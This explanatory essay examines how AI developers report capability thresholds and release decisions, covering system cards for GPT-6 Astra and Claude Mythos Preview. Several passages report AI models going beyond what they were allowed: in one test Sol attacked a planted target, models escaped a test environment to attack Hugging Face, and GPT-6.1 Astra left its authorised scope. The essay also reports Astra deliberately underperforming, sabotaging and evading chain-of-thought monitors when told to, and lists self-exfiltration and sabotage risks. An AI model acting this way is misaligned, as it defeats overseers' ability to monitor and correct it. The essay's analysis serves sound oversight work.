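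### Treating a threshold as reached

As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as having High capability in biology and applies the safeguards that High requires. It says laboratory studies of how much the model helps people may eventually change this classification.

Since May 2025, developers have repeatedly treated a model as having reached a threshold as a precaution, without confirming that it had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month with the protections its framework reserved for models able to give serious help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had definitely passed that threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It did the same with GPT-5 a few weeks later, writing that it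 lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that, based on preliminary tests of Astra's hacking ability, it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that, after more tests, the company believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

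Some of the evidence that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold was weak, as OpenAI acknowledged. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, but OpenAI thought that Astra's memory of known flaws might have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used it to break in. On a version built from newer flaws, Astra did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on hardened targets, which are software with strong built-in defences. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

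A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and building working attacks on them without human help. The expert tests measure something close to this, so deciding whether a model has reached the threshold requires much less inference than in biology, where a quiz about laboratory protocols stands in for a novice making a weapon. OpenAI still had to decide how many systems count as "many". The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A reader could reasonably accept every result and still think OpenAI declared the threshold reached a little early.

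The summary at the start of the card's chapter on dangerous capabilities does not distinguish between the two determinations. It says OpenAI "determined that Astra reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only the later section on biology explains that the High determination was a precaution, so someone who read only the summary would believe that OpenAI had established both.

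### For and against precaution

The main argument for precaution is that good evidence takes longer to gather than a launch schedule allows, and missing a dangerous capability may be much worse than a false alarm. If it is, Rudner's argument implies that the developer should act long before the capability is established. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better prompts and tools. Its framework tells staff to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. Once a company has built safeguards for one model, it can usually keep them on the next at modest cost.

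The complaint is that precaution lets companies stop measuring, since a company that will apply the same safeguards whatever the tests show has little reason to run an expensive study to find out whether they were needed. Anthropic gave a version of this reasoning in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Where a model passes a threshold and the company's safeguards keep the risk low, the company may "go into less detail" on whether the model has crossed the threshold, because this then matters less to the overall risk assessment.

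That is a reasonable way for a company to use its testers' time, and Anthropic has at the same time required itself to say more about overall risk. But the assessment now depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and outsiders need the threshold analysis to judge how much harm could follow if those safeguards failed. A model just over the threshold and one far beyond it may get the same classifiers, but people should want much stronger evidence that the classifiers work on the second model.

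A precautionary classification can also become permanent. OpenAI still described Astra's classification as precautionary in September 2026, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. All four of Astra's High tests were already among those that the Future of Life Institute listed for GPT-5 in 2025. Neither these quizzes nor OpenAI's laboratory studies have settled whether models at this level really help novices. The answer would also be useful to developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't rely on classifiers that users can remove.

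A developer need not wait for proof that a model has reached a threshold before applying safeguards. It should name the study that would settle the question and give a date for it, so that readers can see whether the precaution is temporary.

### Saturated tests and growing reliance on judgement

Precaution is partly a response to a shortage of usable tests. Many older tests are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI has for this reason retired both automated tests it used for the High threshold in cybersecurity, and it is considering retiring two of Astra's four biology tests. Astra's adjusted score was above the line on three of the four, including these two. Without those two, Astra would have had one score above the line and one below.

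Saturation most affects the tests that developers use to show that a model lacks a capability. Under earlier versions of its framework, Anthropic sorted tests by whether they could "rule out" a capability, with a score so low that the model could not plausibly have it, or "rule in" one, with a score high enough to show that it did. The framework required a yes or no for each threshold because the answer determined which safeguards applied. Once a model does well on a rule-out test, the developer can no longer use that test to exclude the capability in that model or later ones.

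Anthropic moved away from this in version 3 of its framework, adopted in February 2026. The company must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but its cards now put less emphasis on ruling in and ruling out. They present the evidence about the model, Anthropic's overall judgement about the thresholds, and what both imply for a separate Risk Report that covers all its models. The Mythos Preview card was the first under the new rules. In it, Anthropic admits that the model saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests. The remaining evidence was weaker, because trends in scores are noisy and describe the past, and staff impressions of the model are subjective and may be unreliable.

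The biological determinations in that card are an example. On the first threshold, for known weapons, Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes, and applied strong classifiers anyway. On the second, for novel weapons, it judged that Mythos Preview fell short because of limits in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. In one trial, biology PhDs and the model itself tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. On another test, the model nearly matched leading experts at designing biological sequences. Anthropic gave more weight to the planning failures, which seems right for a threshold about a whole weapons programme, though an expert who thinks sequence design is the hard part could disagree.

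Anthropic also found the wording of its second threshold too loose. The threshold covers models that "significantly help" capable groups create novel weapons. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this because they make everyone more productive. It took "significantly help" to mean something like giving those groups continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text. A developer that reinterprets a threshold after testing could keep every model below it indefinitely. Anthropic reduced that risk by publishing both readings, but it would be better to settle the new wording before testing the next model.

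The threshold for automated research depends even more on judgement. A model crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Mythos Preview improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

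New tests can restore some objectivity, but they need new cutoff scores. To test for the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI replaced two older tests with three that use unpublished laboratory data, and kept one existing test. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four. It came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell package their genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600, while its predecessor had scored 0.529. OpenAI calls setting cutoffs for the three new tests "difficult", and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to do so. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

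The card then reports that none of the four tests was "above the Critical threshold", but a score can only be above an indicative threshold. OpenAI could have written that Astra scored below four provisional indicative thresholds, and that OpenAI therefore judged that the model had not reached Critical. Readers could then have seen how much that judgment depended on the thresholds.

### Wording for three answers

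Reports should use different words for a threshold that the model has reached, one that it hasn't, and one where the developer doesn't know, and should keep warning signs separate from all three. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of eight developers records that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning "alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks but, in Google's judgment, had not reached the capability threshold itself. Both can be true, because the alert depends on a score, while Google determines whether the model has reached the capability threshold. The comparison lists no classification for xAI's Grok 4 in biology or cybersecurity. Where a developer has made no determination, its report should say "not assessed", or readers may assume that the threshold was not reached.

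A report should also name the version of the framework it applies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. But OpenAI was still using the April 2025 definition when it rated a second model Critical in October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). If the new version changes the definition, "Critical" will mean different things in a 2026 card and a 2027 card.

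The invented company whose model solved 62% of its hacking tasks could use the wordings below, depending on what a further test against defended networks showed. For a threshold that the model has reached:

> We conclude that the model has reached the cyber threshold in version 2 of our framework, meaning it could substantially help a moderately skilled attacker break into defended networks. It solved 62% of tasks on undefended software, above our indicative threshold of 60%. We give more weight to a second test, in which moderately skilled attackers broke into 11 of 40 defended networks with the model's help and 2 of 40 without it. One of our five reviewers thought the networks were too easy.

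For one that it hasn't reached, the company has to explain why a score above the indicative threshold did not decide the matter, and how hard it looked:

> We conclude that the model has not reached the cyber threshold in version 2 of our framework. It scored 62% on undefended software, above our indicative threshold of 60%, so we ran a further test. Moderately skilled attackers, given three days for each network, broke into 2 of 40 defended networks with help from a helpful-only version of the model and 2 of 40 without it. We had decided beforehand that 6 or more successes with the model would lead us to conclude that it had reached the threshold.

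If the company has not yet run the second test, it doesn't know:

> We do not know whether the model has reached the cyber threshold in version 2 of our framework, so we classify its status as **not established**. It scored 62%, above our indicative threshold of 60%, but the 95% interval starts at 55% and the test used undefended software. As a precaution, we are applying the safeguards that the threshold requires. We will test the model against defended networks by 31 March, publish the result, and then confirm or withdraw this classification.

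The third wording commits the company to more than the other two, and some developers will be more comfortable with "treated as High". But the third wording lets a reader come back in April and check.

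## Recording the release decision

The invented company has classified its model's cyber status as not established, but that classification doesn't determine who may use the model. The company still has to choose whether to sell to everyone, only to vetted security firms, or to no one, and it explains that choice in a decision record.

The record should name whoever decided and whoever advised, and list the determinations they relied on. It should describe the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place). It should give the benefits the company expected, any commercial or competitive factors it weighed, the options it rejected and any dissent. Finally, it should state the conditions on the release and what would reverse it. All this can fit on a page:

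> On 3 February our chief executive decided to offer the model only to security firms that pass a background check. Our five-member safety committee had recommended this by four votes to one; the fifth member wanted to wait for our test against defended networks. We do not know whether the model has reached our cyber threshold, so we applied the safeguards that the threshold requires, mainly a set of classifiers. Testers who spent 200 hours looking for ways round the classifiers got the model to solve 28% of our hacking tasks, so we rejected general release. We will consider it if testers given the same time can get the model to solve no more than 5%. Background checks lower the risk further, but a vetted firm could still leak its access, and we have not tested how quickly we would notice. We will withdraw the model if a customer does this. Customers may test only systems that they own or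 have permission to test. In a trial, nine firms used the model to find 140 flaws in their own products. We expect the restriction to cost us about a fifth of this year's revenue from the model. A competitor already sells a model that we think is about as capable, which made us less willing to keep ours in-house.

A press office would probably cut the sentence about the competitor first, but without it readers would assume that the tests alone decided the release. Readers also need to see the rejected options, because they can't judge whether a residual risk is worth taking without knowing what else the company could have done. Outsiders can hold the company to the 5% figure when it later opens the model to everyone.

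### How the developers decide

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company was still applying in October 2026, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to determine whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each to a safeguard. It also covers how well the safeguards work, the residual risk and any notable gaps in the information. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

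The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk, and may do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

These two internal reports contain much of what a public record would need, and OpenAI has promised to publish part of that material. For major deployments, it says it will release "our reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other decisive context, with redactions where necessary. The state laws don't require this disclosure, and the EU Code requires it only in confidence.

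The promise may be hard to enforce. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its SB 53 framework, but OpenAI covers its Californian and European duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If a court treated only the compliance document as the statutory framework, a company could break a promise made in its other document without penalty, unless the promise also counted as a misleading statement.

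OpenAI's procedure has been changing since July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In August the company said it was rewriting the framework.

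In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

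By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these reviews and adds that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the main adviser on releases. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. Perhaps the post is loosely worded, but if "may" is literal, the group's review has become optional.

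Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic instead divides the material between two kinds of document. A Risk Report assesses the overall risk across all the company's models and safeguards, and a system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment. Anthropic doesn't issue a new Risk Report with every model, but if a model is significantly more capable than those in the last one, the company must publish a discussion of what that changes.

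At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how the model affects the latest Risk Report. This determination is about risk, and Anthropic does not name the person who then decides whether to release the model. Assessing each model against an existing Risk Report suits a company whose models share most of their safeguards, but a reader who wants the case for one release may have to combine two documents written months apart.

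Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a relevant threshold only if a corporate governance body finds the model's safety case adequate. Google publishes a model card for each Gemini model, and in November 2025 it added a separate report on the framework's tests for Gemini 3 Pro. These documents mainly report results and determinations.

### When a competitor's conduct counts

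OpenAI's framework has a clause on what it calls marginal risk, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that they are.

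The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If anyone can get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing the same help. But if the other developer has no safeguards, almost any safeguards are more protective. The real limit is then OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

The confirmation requirement could be hard to meet, because a developer that doesn't know what standards its competitors apply can't easily confirm that their safeguards are worse than its own. InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this hurt it competitively. OpenAI gave the pause as an example of the safety choices it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

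OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking the marginal-risk clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from models that other companies have already released. It can do this at every launch, but only the clause requires OpenAI to tell the public. A field for competitive factors would cover both cases.

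Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic takes competitors into account when deciding whether to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under policies like these, a company could release a model that it would have held back if it had no competitors, and readers wouldn't know unless the company said so.

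### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Section 1.2 is titled "Release decision process". The table compares that section, and a few details from the surrounding pages, with the fields of a decision record.

| Field | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|
| Who decided | **Blank.** The text says "we" |
| Who advised | Partial. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model, and Anthropic used their results; what they advised is blank |
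| Determinations relied on | Catastrophic risk remains low, with separate conclusions on known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned models and automated research |
| Safeguards and evidence | Access for a small number of partners; evidence that the partners can keep the model secure is blank |
| Residual risk | Stated for the same four areas; blank for cyberattacks |
| Benefits | Partners that maintain important software can find and fix flaws; no estimate of how many |
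| Commercial and competitive factors | **Blank** |
| Options rejected | General availability, because it could speed up attacks; no other option mentioned |
| Dissent | **Blank** |
| Conditions | Partners may use the model only for cybersecurity |
| What would reverse the decision | **Blank** for this model; the findings will inform later releases and their safeguards |

The strangest gap is the lack of a conclusion about cyberattack risk. Anthropic restricted the model largely because of its hacking ability, yet none of the four risk conclusions concerns hacking, even though the card has a whole chapter of cyber tests. Biological risk didn't drive the decision, but Anthropic still judged that the risk from novel biological weapons would stay low under general release. The card gives no comparable estimate for cybersecurity.

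This probably happened because Anthropic organised its risk conclusions around its policy, which did not require the restriction. If a developer records only the reasons its framework covers, its report will omit the actual reason for any decision made on other grounds.

Anthropic disclosed more about its earlier decision to give staff wide access to an early version of the model. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared. Anthropic also admitted that late in its evaluations it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

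The blank in the last row became important within months. By September, Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public, relying on its cybersecurity safeguards. If Anthropic had stated in April how strong such safeguards would need to be, readers could have compared the actual safeguards with that standard.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. It kept the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

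The public learned about the model's main weakness the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the system card, makes seven points about the launch, and the fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over that text and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

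Readers have to piece together OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model anyway from the same overview. OpenAI regards alignment, the model's tendency to behave as intended, as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It found Astra better aligned than Sol, and the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's outside work that involves tools for signs of misbehaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It gives no figure, but Constantin reported that a related kind of monitoring, now mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs, adds roughly 20% to the computing they need.

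Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol depends on detecting misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which has become harder. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought includes less incriminating content, some of the drop in flags may reflect misbehaviour that the graders couldn't see.

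Tests that count actions are better evidence on this point. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a second target in the surrounding test software that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol substantially attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this test covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of task, and that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results can show. A decision record would have shown which of these tests most influenced the release decision.

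The overview doesn't record who made the decision, which options were rejected or whether anyone disagreed. It also doesn't state how much harder to monitor a model would have to become before OpenAI held it back. Without that limit, if models keep getting harder to monitor, the company could accept a slightly larger loss with each release and never have to hold one back.

A record would also have had to address commitments that OpenAI made before the launch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said in August it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before deployment. The record could have listed which of them evaluated the model and what they concluded.

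The other commitment, in the 2025 framework, requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework specifies only a High standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back certain larger runs until it had set stricter requirements for them, restarting one on 28 August. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced the determination and described the safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI released the model two days later. It may well have met its own rule, but readers have to piece together the sequence from several posts to check.

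The public learned much less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November post, OpenAI mentions the model only as an example of holding back when "we need more time to meet our safety standards".

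That sentence gives a vague reason, but it doesn't identify the standard or how far short the model fell. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. If OpenAI had published a three-line record for GPT-6.1 Astra, naming the requirement it missed and the result that would have satisfied it, readers could have checked whether the later model met that requirement. California's law requires nothing in this case, because OpenAI never deployed GPT-6.1 Astra.

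Companies give just as little explanation for delays in training. According to InfoCom, Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents, but did not give another reason.

### Objections to publishing reasons

A company's lawyers will be the first to object to publishing the commercial factors in a release decision. A sentence such as "we expect the restriction to cost us a fifth of this year's revenue" would look bad in court after an accident, especially if the company had later lifted the restriction. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of lost control and of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A published list of commercial factors would be useful evidence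 in a suit like that.

Keeping the reasons private protects a company less than it seems to, because a court can usually order the company to produce its internal documents. OpenAI's framework already commits it to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. A record made before an accident can also help a company defend itself, by showing that it took the danger seriously and had evidence for its choice.

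Publication still adds some legal risk, since it helps people who might otherwise never have found grounds to sue. SB 53's good-faith exception probably wouldn't stop a plaintiff from using an accurate statement as evidence of carelessness. A legislature that wanted candid records would have to decide whether to limit that use. Such a limit would have a drawback, because people should be able to sue a company that knowingly took a bad risk to save its revenue.

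Some companies will certainly decide first and write the reasons afterwards, choosing whichever ones sound best. This is a good argument against a single box headed "reasons", but a weaker one against a record with specific fields. A false vote count or date is harder to get away with than an invented motive, because it contradicts documents that colleagues have seen. A company that records what would make it reverse the decision is also exposed if it later ignores that condition.

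Even a reason written for show can constrain the next decision. OpenAI defended Astra partly by arguing that better alignment made up for weaker monitoring. If a future model is both harder to monitor and worse aligned, OpenAI won't be able to use that defence, and anyone who kept the September overview can point this out.

The objection that publication would reduce candour is harder to answer. Members of a safety committee may soften their advice if they expect it to appear in the press, or give it informally to keep it out of the minutes. The company would then have a fuller public record, but its internal discussion would be worse, which would do more harm than good if that discussion is what stops dangerous releases.

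Publishing the substance of a dissent without the dissenter's name is a partial remedy. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of four outside evaluators it signed up in November, addresses a similar problem (thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo may talk to OpenAI's employees, but it can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A decision record could follow the same pattern: "One member dissented. We have withheld the reasons, which concern an unrepaired flaw in our monitoring."

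On a committee of five, colleagues will often guess who dissented. OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of its advisory group every year, so it could quietly decline to reappoint a persistent dissenter. Leaving names out of the public record wouldn't protect that person, but longer terms or appointment by the board might.

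## When to publish, for which version, and what may be withheld

A developer that has written down its results, determinations and reasons for release still has to decide when to publish them, make sure the report describes the version of the model that people can use, and choose what to leave out.

### Timing

Publishing before release lets outsiders object while the company can still change its plans. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's Critical cyber determination two days before it released the model and its system card. That may help customers prepare, but no outside expert could check the evidence in two days, especially without the full card. With longer notice, though, competitors learn what is coming, and the final scores may not exist yet because developers often keep changing a model until the last hours. A developer could get most of the benefit by publishing its determinations and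 planned safeguards a few weeks early and its final scores on release day.

The default legal deadline for these reports is release day. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the EU Code's safety chapter, requires signatories to give the AI Office their Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. They can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report immediately. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as reasoning that humans find harder to read. The test results can come later, so the AI Office may read a company's justification up to three weeks before the evidence for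 it. This order is defensible because a company that is launching must already have its reasons, while writing up the tests takes time. But it also gives the company up to three weeks to describe its results in a way that suits the reasons it has already filed.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the March version was experimental and that it would publish the card once the model became generally available. In the meantime, people used the model without knowing what Google's safety tests had found. California's law now makes such a delay harder to justify, because it exempts only access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company could argue that an experimental release is a kind of evaluation, but that argument would be hard to defend for a chatbot open to ordinary consumers.

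Some risks begin before release, when the developer's own staff start using the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines six ways in which the model could cause harm by acting on its own inside an organisation, including sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code and copying itself out of the company's control. It leaves out risks from outside use because Anthropic had not opened the model to general access. The risks it covers had already existed for six weeks when it was published.

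Publishing at first internal use has drawbacks too. The developer doesn't yet know the model well, and thieves can learn from an announcement that the weights exist. California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk avoid alerting thieves, but only the state sees them. As a compromise, Anthropic's policy called for a public discussion within 30 days, and in April 2026 critics asked whether the company had complied.

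### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to publish a discussion whenever it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, explaining how that model changed its latest Risk Report. Anthropic also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Any model Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research would qualify automatically.

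Anthropic published the system card and the risk update for Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after it put the model into internal use. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke the public-deployment rule. Launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft had access before the announcement, and many had been using the model for several weeks. On 7 April Anthropic said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations, and in the system card it cited the public-deployment rule to explain why it was publishing the risk discussion. The policy did not define "public". The post argues that if access for those other organisations counted as public deployment, the launch partners' earlier access must have counted too, particularly since a misbehaving model could do enormous damage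 from inside the partner companies.

A commenter who doesn't work at Anthropic defended the company, arguing that a deployment is public only when the general public can use the model, so this rule required nothing of Anthropic in April. He said the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card, or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release. Others replied that this reading leaves the policy with no rule for a limited release to outsiders. One complained that Anthropic habitually implies commitments and then falls back on their literal wording.

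The post's author is less sure whether Anthropic broke the internal-use rule. The 30 days start when Anthropic *determines* that a model qualifies, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. The discussion was late only if Anthropic had decided this by about 8 March. It may never have done so, because it rated the model's overall alignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can disagree about whether a small increase is significant. The author also consulted Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, which rated a breach as more likely than the author did.

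The public-deployment complaint is the stronger of the two because it relies on Anthropic's own description of the release. But the evidence that the policy was badly drafted is clearer than the evidence that Anthropic broke it. The author thinks the details matter little for the largest risks, except as a sign of whether the company can follow its own checklist.

Anthropic could have avoided both arguments by starting the clock at an event whose date nobody can dispute, such as the first day of general staff use or the first day anyone outside the company had access. The definition of deployment in California's SB 53 comes close to this but depends on the purpose of the access. Early access for partners would count if they were given the model mainly to secure their own software, but not if it was mainly to evaluate the model.

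### Which model the report describes

A report published on time can still describe a different model from the one on sale, because developers may continue training after the main tests, add tools later, or sell the same weights in several configurations.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive product for complex tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the Thinking version. The LessWrong post *the current sota model was released without safety evals* ("sota" is short for state of the art) objected that Pro had no public safety results, although it was probably the best system in the world for several dangerous tasks. According to the post, the same gap had come to light by accident with GPT-5.2 Pro, when a biology benchmark meant for the Thinking version was run on Pro instead, at a cost of $6,000, and Pro did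 considerably better.

According to a substantial correction added later, Pro seems to be the Thinking model with scaffolding (software around the model) that runs several lines of reasoning at once and picks the best answer, so it is probably not a separate model. Others had raised the problem before, starting with o3-pro in 2025.

For its earlier Pro products, OpenAI held that tests of the underlying model also covered the product built on it. It referred users of o3-pro to the card for o3. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting for parallel computing. In the same card, as quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post, OpenAI called gpt-5-thinking's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's, so it did not repeat most of the tests. It did repeat the biology tests, because the model was close to the High threshold and parallel computing can raise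 scores.

That is a sensible way to choose which tests to repeat. The invented company's model solved 62% of its hacking tasks on one attempt and 74% within five. A product that made five attempts and kept whichever one worked would score 74% with the same weights. Both figures are above the company's 60% indicative threshold, so testing the product separately would not change whether the threshold is crossed. If the threshold were 70%, the product would cross it but the model on a single attempt would not.

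The remaining complaint after the correction is that readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had gone through this reasoning for GPT-5.4 Pro, which one sentence in the card would have made clear. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had said of o3-pro that if the company skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should just say so.

#### Capability that arrives after the tests

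OpenAI at least knew about its own Pro setting. Outsiders also build tools and scaffolding that the developer never saw. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that testing before release is becoming less informative for this reason. They call an improvement that doesn't come from a better base model a non-model gain, and describe three kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power on each answer. One such technique brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.
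- **Systems gain** comes from tools, scaffolding or narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data.

Non-model gains cost less than training a new model, and once someone publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. One could object that the base model still limits what scaffolding can achieve, and many of the most impressive demonstrations did use leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that base models matter, but argue that non-model gains let more people do something dangerous even if the best systems improve no further. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators shifted some responsibility to the companies that build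 on its models. The paper's examples still support its main point, though it doesn't measure how large these gains usually are or how often developers miss them.

If this is right, a capability score describes what testers could get out of a model on a certain date with certain resources. Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model can do in total. They also suggest that developers watch public leaderboards for new techniques and retest models already on sale.

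The EU Code requires a Model Report to describe each version on sale or in use and how the risks and safeguards differ between them. The company must update the report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially changes what the model can do, or if better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong. When the company makes the change itself, it must finish the update before the changed model reaches the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its framework.

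A developer can deal with most mismatches in a few lines:

> We ran the hacking test on the version of 20 January. The released version had nine more days of training, mainly to stop it refusing harmless requests. We gave the released version 50 of the 200 tasks, chosen at random, and it solved 32; the earlier version had solved 31 of the same 50. This check would reveal only a large change. We have not tested the setting that makes several attempts at once, which we expect to score higher.

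### Change logs

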